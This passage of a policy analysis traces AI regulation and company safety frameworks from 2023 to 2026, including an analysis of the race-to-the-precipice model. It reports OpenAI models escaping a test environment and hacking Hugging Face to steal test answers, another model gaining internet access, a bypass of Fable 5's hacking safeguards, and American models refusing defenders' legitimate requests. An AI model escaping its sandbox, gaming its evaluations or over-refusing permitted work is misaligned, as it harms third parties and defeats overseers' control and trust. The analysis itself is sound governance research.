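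| September–November 2026 | Trump calls AI fears a "hoax", then accepts some guardrails | No new rule | Safety and the lead over China | Unclear |
| By December 2026 | Members of Congress propose three strict laws | Proposed tightening | Danger from frontier models | Incidents and new capabilities |

Of the five steps that tightened a rule, only the nudification ban clearly followed harm to people. The others followed a new capability or a newly found flaw. The claim that rules tighten after incidents is therefore too narrow, because officials have mostly tightened rules when AI looked more dangerous, before it had done serious damage.

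### The rules that followed ChatGPT

*General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. How fast each government responded depended largely on the powers it already had. Italy's data protection authority used existing privacy law to block ChatGPT about 120 days after its launch, following a leak of users' data, and lifted the block a few weeks later. China's rules for generative AI took effect 258 days after the launch and built on its earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. Biden signed an executive order on AI after 334 days, and EU negotiators agreed the AI Act after 373.

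Biden's order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), made developers of frontier models share safety-test information with the government. It cites the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing". Its statement of purpose lists harms that careless use could cause, such as fraud and threats to national security, but mentions no incident.

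The EU's rules for general-purpose models had a longer history. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, would have regulated AI by use. A system for screening job applicants would face strict duties, while a spam filter would not. The proposal had no obvious category for a single model that could do both jobs and thousands of others.

Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*, argues that EU negotiators were considering general-purpose AI before ChatGPT appeared, contrary to critics who say it caught them by surprise. The Future of Life Institute and others pointed out the gap in the draft's coverage of these systems in August 2021. The Slovenian presidency of the Council, where member governments negotiate, raised it that November. By late 2022 those governments had agreed that providers of general-purpose systems should have some duties. Uuk works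 for the institute and helped shape the provisions, so he is partly defending his own work, but the dates support him.

ChatGPT made regulation more politically urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed separate duties for the models themselves. That autumn, France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged the Parliament's position, and the final negotiation lasted 36 hours. The compromise requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, though the duties are lighter for most open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, secure them and report serious incidents.

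Romano describes something similar in finance, where legislators in a crisis take up a proposal that advocates have been promoting for years. In this case the opportunity came from a popular product, and legislators had more than two years to work on the proposal.

In a hand-coded count of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025, the rate rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's launch (fewer than two a year) to 1.00 a month afterwards, although no major AI disaster had occurred. News coverage of AI was also at its most positive in this later period, which fits poorly with the view that frightening stories drive regulation.

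The statistical tests behind the count were inconclusive about whether public attention, measured by internet searches, led to regulation, or whether attention, news coverage, new capabilities and laws all rose together. Once the analysis accounted for search interest, the volume of news coverage did not help predict regulation.

The count has other limits. One person did the coding, and the main comparison is between the periods before and after the end of 2022, so anything else that changed around then might explain the rise. The count also includes regulatory events of any kind, so a higher number doesn't show that the rules became stricter. It can't show whether rules loosen under competition, and it stops before the events of 2026.

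### The loosening that followed an election

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119* records. A second order, published in the Federal Register (2025) later that month, required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that hindered "America's global AI dominance".

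That is a competitive reason, but the timing suggests that the election led to the repeal. The Republican Party had promised it in its July 2024 platform. DeepSeek released R1, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors, on the day of the repeal, too late to have prompted it. Fear of China may have helped shape the party's position earlier, but no particular advance by a rival set off the repeal.

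In June 2025, the US government turned the US AI Safety Institute, which tested frontier models, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) says officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations". The statement also gives the centre the new job of guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

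This was a smaller loosening than the language suggests. The centre kept the job of testing models for risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Its purpose changed most. A regulator told to promote an industry may be slower to restrain it, as Ireland's central bank was before 2008 even though its payroll was growing.

Some states moved the other way. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that New York and California passed laws on frontier models while federal policy was permissive. Both states had Democratic governors. The Justice Department, meanwhile, joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. An American developer could therefore face looser federal policy and tighter state law in the same year.

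### A European law that went both ways

It is harder to tell why the EU delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring. Many of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves the date to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products.

The law's stated reason is that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up the authorities to apply them. This is believable, since a company can't easily comply with a duty before the standard explaining it is finished. But the Council of the EU also called the law a step towards "a more competitive European Union". Its press release, the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the wider simplification programme to two reports on Europe's economy, including Mario Draghi's on competitiveness.

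A delay would have been enough to deal with late standards, but the law also made some permanent changes. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient. The law also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope and left the Commission to write equivalent safety requirements under machinery law. These changes suggest that EU governments wanted lighter rules as well as more time.

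The Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the Greens and the Left accused the EU of having "yielded to blackmail", while several groups thought the law did not go far enough. Both camps could have called the law a response to competition, but they disagreed about whether competition was a good reason for it.

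The same law bans AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Pisonero Hernández links the ban to the scandal over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to undress others in photographs. Of the rules in the European record, this ban comes closest to one prompted by an incident. Even the Greens and the Left, who opposed reopening the AI Act, welcomed the ban.

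The choice of baseline also matters when judging this law. The press release describes a shorter grace period for companies that must mark AI-generated content, but it is shorter only than the one the Commission proposed. The original AI Act had no such grace period, so the law gave companies with existing systems four more months.

The EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose models, and from August 2, 2026, the Commission could fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Those rules apply mainly to a few large developers, most of them American, while the high-risk duties apply to many ordinary European companies. A government worried about its own industry would be likely to delay the high-risk duties and leave the general-purpose rules alone.

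### Mythos and the order Trump didn't sign

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and held it back from general release because it could find unknown flaws in software. That week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of large banks to an urgent meeting. They wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The White House chief of staff soon arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*.

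These officials were responding to attacks that might happen. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes the change as a "regulatory winter" thawing into a "regulatory spring". But officials disagreed about the pace. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Bessent complained privately that policy was moving too slowly.

The White House drafted an order under which companies could volunteer new models for government review before release. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) attributes the draft to concern about models like Mythos. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand. Lawfare reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back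 off AI executive order* (2026) says that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also played a key role in lobbying against the order.

Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). This is the best evidence in the American record that competition holds rules back, because Trump gave rivalry with China as his reason for not signing a specific order, after lobbying by people in the industry. Sacks and Zuckerberg may have had other reasons for opposing the order, but Trump repeated the argument about China.

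Twelve days later Trump signed a narrower version (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers may then give the government up to 30 days' access to a covered model before they share it with other trusted partners. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

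This was a slight tightening of the rules in force on June 1. The rules were still looser than in late 2023, because Biden's order had required developers to hand over safety information, while Trump's only invited them to take part. Models had become far more capable between the two orders.

### Three weeks of export controls

On June 12, ten days after the government said it was not requiring licences, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed one before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the version for general use, with safeguards against hacking. Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a law firm's account of that summer, says Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. It could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

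Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to produce code for attacking software. It is debatable whether this was a serious near miss. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

This resembles the rule-making Romano describes, in which officials act fast on a danger they only partly understand. But the department imposed these controls by letter, which an official can withdraw far more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. If the controls were a mistake, the department reversed it within two to three weeks, whereas Congress took eight years to exempt the smallest companies from a costly part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

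In return, Anthropic agreed to give the government access to frontier models before release, to report malicious activity and to work on a common security standard. It also added a safeguard that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI, whose new mission had seemed to downgrade safety, checked the safeguard and judged it extraordinarily strong. The centre's testing capacity had survived the loosening of 2025, so the government could use it when it wanted to a year later.

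The rules did not return to where they had started. Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, but it set no criteria for deciding when either had happened. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 Sol until July 9 at the government's request. Spencer Fane argues that the threat of criminal penalties made the supposedly voluntary system coercive in practice. A list of written rules would leave out most of this, as it would the changes in enforcement that Dagher found in financial booms.

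### After the Hugging Face incident

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test's answers. No one had told them to. Some experts quickly called the incident the "warning shot" that advocates of stricter rules had been expecting. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory independent testing and disclosure of security incidents.

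Neither company asked for more regulation. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself, partly because American models kept refusing requests that looked like preparations for an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for unrestricted open models that defenders could run themselves. Robert Trager, an Oxford governance researcher, expected governments to restrict such models instead, which would oblige governments to help defend the organisations that lost access to them.

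The same happened in the Senate, where a group of members wrote to the administration on August 3, citing the hack as proof that the government could not be "passive". They asked which standards and legal powers it would use to restrict a model, and how a company could appeal. But they also treated competition as a limit on government action, complaining that unpredictable restrictions hurt American competitiveness and encouraged customers to adopt Chinese models.

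The June order's August 1 deadline for a testing framework passed with no framework made public. Three days later the White House reviewed a draft with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the framework is or whether officials later relax it.

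Trump's own statements on AI risk changed during the autumn. On September 14 he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On October 4 he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Between the two statements, OpenAI paused its most advanced training for eleven days after a model gained limited internet access, but there is no clear evidence that this changed Trump's mind.

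In early November, President Trump said he didn't mind guardrails if they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful handling but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These remarks changed no rule, but they suggest that within a few weeks he felt pressure both to guard against AI's risks and to avoid restricting it.

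In early June, before the hack, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft law that would require large frontier developers to report on safety and accept independent checks. It would also override state laws on frontier AI safety for three years.

The proposals under discussion by early December were tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on the pace of development. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but the MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced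 model, which is the kind of licence that Trump's June order disclaims.

The summer's events probably helped make these proposals stricter, though Transformer reports that the SAFE AI Act draft has only one Republican backer. None of the three had become law by December 4, so by the baseline used here, they had not tightened any rules.

### Robotaxis, where regulators can suspend a permit

Driverless taxis offer a cleaner test because regulators can grant and revoke their permits. In August 2023, California let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours. On October 2, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

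Three weeks later the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise soon halted driverless operations across the country, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Regulators eased restrictions in two stages. In March 2024, five months after the crash, California allowed Waymo to expand to Los Angeles and further down the San Francisco Peninsula. In April 2025, the federal Department of Transportation relaxed its crash-reporting rules and widened a programme of exemptions from vehicle safety standards. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the country was in a race with China.

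This case resembles the claimed pattern, in which rules tighten after an incident and then loosen under competition, but different regulators made the two changes, with an election in between. Waymo had also driven millions of miles without a comparable scandal, so some of the loosening may have been a reasonable response to evidence.

The case also shows an advantage of permits. California could punish the company responsible within weeks, without passing a law, and leave its competitor on the road. The federal government had no comparable procedure for frontier models in June 2026, so it used its export-control powers. That meant it had to frame its concern about a model's safeguards as a question about the nationality of the model's users.

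### Incidents in the middle of a boom

Pressure to loosen bank rules and pressure to tighten them mostly come at different times, because a crash ends the boom and weakens the industry. The AI incidents of 2026 neither ended the boom nor weakened the industry. In June, the government forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models. On November 19, the company went public in the largest share offering on record, raising about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). A bank that had lost its licence to lend in June would be unlikely to raise that much by November. Trump spoke against robust regulation on the day of the offering.

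When incidents and competition put pressure on governments at the same time, they tend to affect the same decision. Mythos led to an order, but fear of losing to China weakened it before Trump signed it. Commerce imposed controls and soon withdrew them. EU legislators put a delay and a ban in the same law. In a banking cycle, the tightening and loosening might have come years apart, with different people in charge.

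This makes it harder to follow a simple rule from banking, such as tightening when times are good. An AI regulator can't wait for competition to slow before it responds to an incident, and can't count on an incident to weaken the companies' opposition. But incidents during a boom give some warning while development is still under way, whereas a bank's losses usually become visible only after it has made the bad loans.

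The difference between AI and banking may depend on the size of the incidents. Some security experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident, and the Hugging Face hack was much smaller than that. A disaster that killed many people could end the AI boom and lead to a sequence much closer to banking's. The contrast is strong but not complete, because financial booms also have scandals before the crash, and Parliament passed the Bubble Act while South Sea shares were still rising.

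### Elections, capability and public attention

Party control explains the loosening of 2025 better than incidents or competition do, because Trump had promised it and then won the election. Party control explains 2026 less well, since Trump, who had removed the duty to share test results, then restricted two commercial models, which Biden's order had never done. Fortune also reports that much of Trump's political base favours AI regulation, so Republican voters are not united against it.

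Rising AI capability better explains the tightening. Authorities in Italy, China, the United States and the EU all acted within about eight months of one another in 2023, despite very different politics. The response to Mythos came within days of its announcement. But capabilities also rose throughout 2025, when the US government was loosening its rules.

Governments may respond differently to a more capable model depending on which country built it. Officials asked what attackers might do with Mythos, an American model, but worried about falling behind when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. Three weeks after R1's release, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. If the country of origin does matter, the same technical advance can lead to tighter or looser rules, which would explain why capability alone predicts them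 badly. But two models are weak evidence, and Vance's party already favoured lighter rules.

The remaining possible explanation is public attention. Earlier breakthroughs, such as the AlphaGo program's 2016 victory over a champion Go player, seem to have produced no direct regulatory response. OpenAI had also offered developers a capable language model since 2020. Governments acted only after ChatGPT introduced the technology to the public, which suggests that they respond to new capabilities only when those capabilities attract attention. Mythos complicates this explanation because Anthropic never released it for general use, and attention from a few senior officials and bank executives was enough to prompt a response.

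The number of people who notice an incident may affect the kind of rule that follows. A few alarmed officials could call a meeting or restrict a model within days, and reverse themselves almost as fast. Legislation needs attention from more people for longer. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, doubted that the Hugging Face hack alone would lead to regulation, but thought it might in combination with Mythos a few months earlier. By early December, the two together had led to stricter bills in Congress but no federal statute.

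## Do AI companies relax their own safety rules when rivals advance?

A company can rewrite its safety framework without a legislature's approval, so the effects of competition should appear there sooner than in law. So far, competition has weakened developers' promises about future models more than their practices for current ones. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its safeguards after an incident, even though it was still competing with rivals.

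### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, offers a simple model of why a company that fears disaster might still cut safety. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and only one can win. Chance gives each team a level of capability. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which slows it down:

score = capability − safety

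The team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30% chance of disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own safe win at 1, and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and at 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

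Suppose firm A leads firm B by 0.3 in capability, both know this, and enmity is 0.6, so each values the other's safe win at 0.4. If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, B can win by choosing just under 0.5. That is worth almost 0.5 to B, while letting A win is worth only 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. B therefore cuts its safety, and A has to cut too. The cutting stops when A reaches 0.5. B would then have to go below 0.2 to win, and letting A win is already worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. In general, as long as the result is no more than 1:

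leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity

A wins, with a 50% chance of disaster. If B narrows the gap to 0.1, A's safety falls to 0.17 and the chance of disaster rises to 83%. With a lead of 0.6 or more, A could choose full safety. A's technology and its opinion of the danger are the same in all three cases.

More rivals and more information about who is ahead both make the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

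| Number of teams | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Each team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

With more teams, the leader is likely to have a closer rival. Information makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that can see a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. If the teams are less hostile to one another, the last two columns can swap order, but the race is always safest when the teams know nothing. AI developers know a good deal about one another because they publish test results and sell their models to anyone.

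The model has one race and one prize, whereas real developers release new systems every few months and can learn from a near miss. Its teams gain nothing from safety except avoiding disaster, but a real developer can also lose customers or face a government order if its system proves unsafe. The teams also know the exact odds of disaster and can't make binding agreements. Because of these simplifications, the model can explain why a close rival gives a company reason to cut back on safety, but it can't predict how far a particular company will do so.

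### What the competitor clauses allow

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, and to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It made an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. But it said in a footnote that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose such a risk.

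Later clauses set a much lower bar. The table compares the main ones.

| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Be about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent | Loosen its restrictions substantially | Consult governments and, where possible, explain the case publicly |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Reach a dangerous capability, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act |
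| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Fail to adopt similar safeguards | Hold back from adopting its own | None stated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Develop or release a model with a dangerous capability without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards against that capability | Confirm the facts, announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk |

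The date of Anthropic's broader clause comes from *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), an assessment by Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance centre GovAI. The clause was a footnote that was still in Anthropic's May 2025 policy. The reasoning was that if a careless rival had already created a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it by lowering its own safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the strictest conditions of the later clauses. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, while Anthropic could have acted on an expectation. But even these conditions become easier to meet as the situation gets worse. Once a dangerous model without safeguards is on the market, another one adds less to the total risk. Staying more protective than the rival is also easy if the rival has almost no protection. If several developers reasoned this way, each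 could truthfully call its own contribution small, much as a bank ignores how its borrowing affects the value of other banks' assets.

Fortune (2025) reports that critics of the new framework objected to the clause, among other points. Under a less visible passage, OpenAI's internal safety group considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when it decides whether the safeguards on any new model are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce publicly when this affects the decision.

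The April 2025 update both loosened and tightened OpenAI's rules. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk, saying it didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, and began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate risk. OpenAI didn't mention a rival in explaining either change, so competition is only one possible reason for a looser rule.

### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

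Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24. The policy separates the safeguards Anthropic will apply whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to apply alone. Anthropic kept its existing protections against people using its models to make chemical or biological weapons, but made stronger security to stop foreign governments from stealing its models an industry recommendation. It also dropped its implied promise to pause if risks became unacceptable.

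An appendix lists Anthropic's remaining promises, which depend on its rivals' positions. The promises to delay apply only to a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into a single year.

| Where rivals stand | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have such a model | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
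| Every rival that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row is implied, since the appendix has no commitment for that case. In the race model, danger is greatest in that same case. Like firm A in the example, Anthropic promises to spend a large lead on safety but makes no such promise about a small one.

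Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, without restoring the old promise. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, which it called a clarification. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, the power to request external reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July kept the same three commitments about rivals and reduced the number of employees guaranteed a fully unredacted risk report from all regular-clearance staff to at least 200.

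These commitments may soon matter. In a securities filing it amended in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. Whether it must delay anything now depends largely on its own judgement of how close and how careful its rivals are.

### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which one company's restraint achieves little unless others join in. If one developer paused while the rest carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen". It was therefore preparing for a race it expected, and it did not cite a particular rival's model as the cause.

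Anthropic (2026) also gives other reasons in its announcement. It had expected its tests to show clearly when a model became dangerous, but the results were often ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high. This ambiguity made it hard to persuade governments and other companies to act. The US government had also shifted its focus towards competitiveness and growth. And some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable foreign intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to build alone.

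Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to underestimate its models' capabilities. He explains that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to pause or slow down, at great commercial cost and, in his view, with little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. German banks had a similar incentive under Basel II, and their risk estimates were too low.

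Anthropic raised the capability threshold for one of its safeguards just as its models seemed to be getting close to it. The old threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to show in writing how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic announced on February 10, 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic did not use the uncertainty to avoid all scrutiny, since it had already published a report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6.

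Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic is the first to defect in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both sides do better if both hold back. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity. If he is right, those companies would not slow down even if they could see the pause and trust it. He doesn't name them, which makes the claim hard to check.

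### Whether the new policy is weaker

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but came to see it more favourably. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn public attention and perhaps government action, and keeping it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously. A report that admits high risk but defends the release anyway would draw much less attention. They also fear that other developers, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, will drop commitments without adding anything in return.

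Anthropic did not, however, lower any safeguard it already had in place. The policy now requires risk reports every three to six months, which also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risks. Williams and Freund prefer an honest statement of what Anthropic will do, because they doubted that it would ever have paused, and the old footnote allowed it not to. But Anthropic still largely assesses its own work, because the policy requires an outside review only in narrow circumstances.

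The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), arguing that nothing in the new version is a commitment. That is too strong, since Anthropic promises to keep its current protections and publish the reports. His claim is closer to the truth for the company's published safety goals, which Anthropic says are "not hard commitments".

Judged by the rule in force, version 3.0 loosened Anthropic's policy because it withdrew duties that would have applied to more capable models. Cancelling a scheduled rise in bank capital requirements would loosen the rules in the same way, even though no bank's current requirement would fall. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old policy had an escape clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards when a rival was careless, but it is not trivial. Anthropic had to justify using that clause, whereas it now starts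 from the lower level and promises to go higher only if it has a clear lead or its rivals do the same.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that companies tighten their rules when something goes wrong. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then decided case by case which work could safely restart.

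On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models with "high" capability, and also during development for those with critical capability.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, 2026, describes the wider response. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, along with many uses of Astra. OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring to all such training and testing of its stronger models with tools. The monitoring used about a fifth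 as much computing power as the work it checked, which is a substantial amount for a company competing with rivals.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI insisted that the changes were not damage control after the hack and spoke of preparing for other developers to reach the same capabilities. The Astra results would probably have led to a rewrite anyway, because OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the critical level. But in its August statement, OpenAI named the Hugging Face incident as one of two developments that made the work more urgent, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also links the changes to both. The first pause began right after the hack and is hard to explain without it.

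The eleven-day pause that began on September 20 had a more obvious cause. A research model had just gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out the rules that followed. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

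Like governments in the same months, OpenAI responded to new capabilities and near misses without waiting for serious harm. In some cases it acted within days, much faster than a legislature could. It also decided alone when to end each pause.

### Asking for a slowdown that binds everyone

On July 28, a week after OpenAI disclosed the hack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. The timing suggests that the hack helped the letter attract support, but organisers could have been preparing it for some time.

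In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and in November he proposed legislation that included a waiting period between major models. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI backed the September call, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

The race model explains why rivals would agree on this while writing competitor clauses. Each firm has good reason to want a rule, but also to break it if it isn't enforced. In the two-firm example, A wins with a safety level of 0.5, which is worth 0.5 to A and 0.2 to B. If both firms had to choose full safety, A would still win and both payoffs would double, to 1 for A and 0.4 for B. But if A kept to the agreement, B could cut its safety to just under 0.7, win the race and get almost 0.7 instead of 0.4.

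A less generous explanation is that a company gives up nothing by supporting a slowdown until someone imposes it. A leading company might also like a rule that makes it harder for others to catch up. We can't tell from the call alone which explanation is right. The evidence would be stronger if the same companies supported a specific bill that restricted their own next model, or agreed to let outsiders check that they had slowed down. Williams and Freund made a similar point about Anthropic in the spring, arguing that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation.

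### Rivals, or rules that start to bind

Competition clearly shaped the wording of these frameworks, but it is less clear that a rival's progress caused any particular change. The timing of Anthropic's revisions fits its own models approaching a threshold better than it fits rivals' advances. In May 2025, the month it first had to apply its stricter security standard, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that such thefts mattered little to the dangers the standard addressed. In February 2026, when its leaders thought models could reach the higher thresholds within about two years, it dropped the promise to pause.

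The two explanations are connected, because a company that pauses loses far more when rivals are close. A promise about a distant threshold is easy to make. As the threshold approaches, the company learns how much it would lose by keeping the promise, and much of that loss would come from competition. The company might therefore loosen its framework late in a competitive boom, even if no single release by a rival prompted the change.

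A handful of companies can't show how general this pattern is. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind copy from one another, so their clauses are not three independent pieces of evidence. Between 2023 and 2026, models also became more capable, rivals multiplied and American politics turned against regulation, and no comparable group of developers escaped these pressures. The evidence also comes mostly from companies that wrote detailed public promises. A developer that never promised to pause has no such promise to drop, so it can look more consistent than Anthropic even if it does less about safety.

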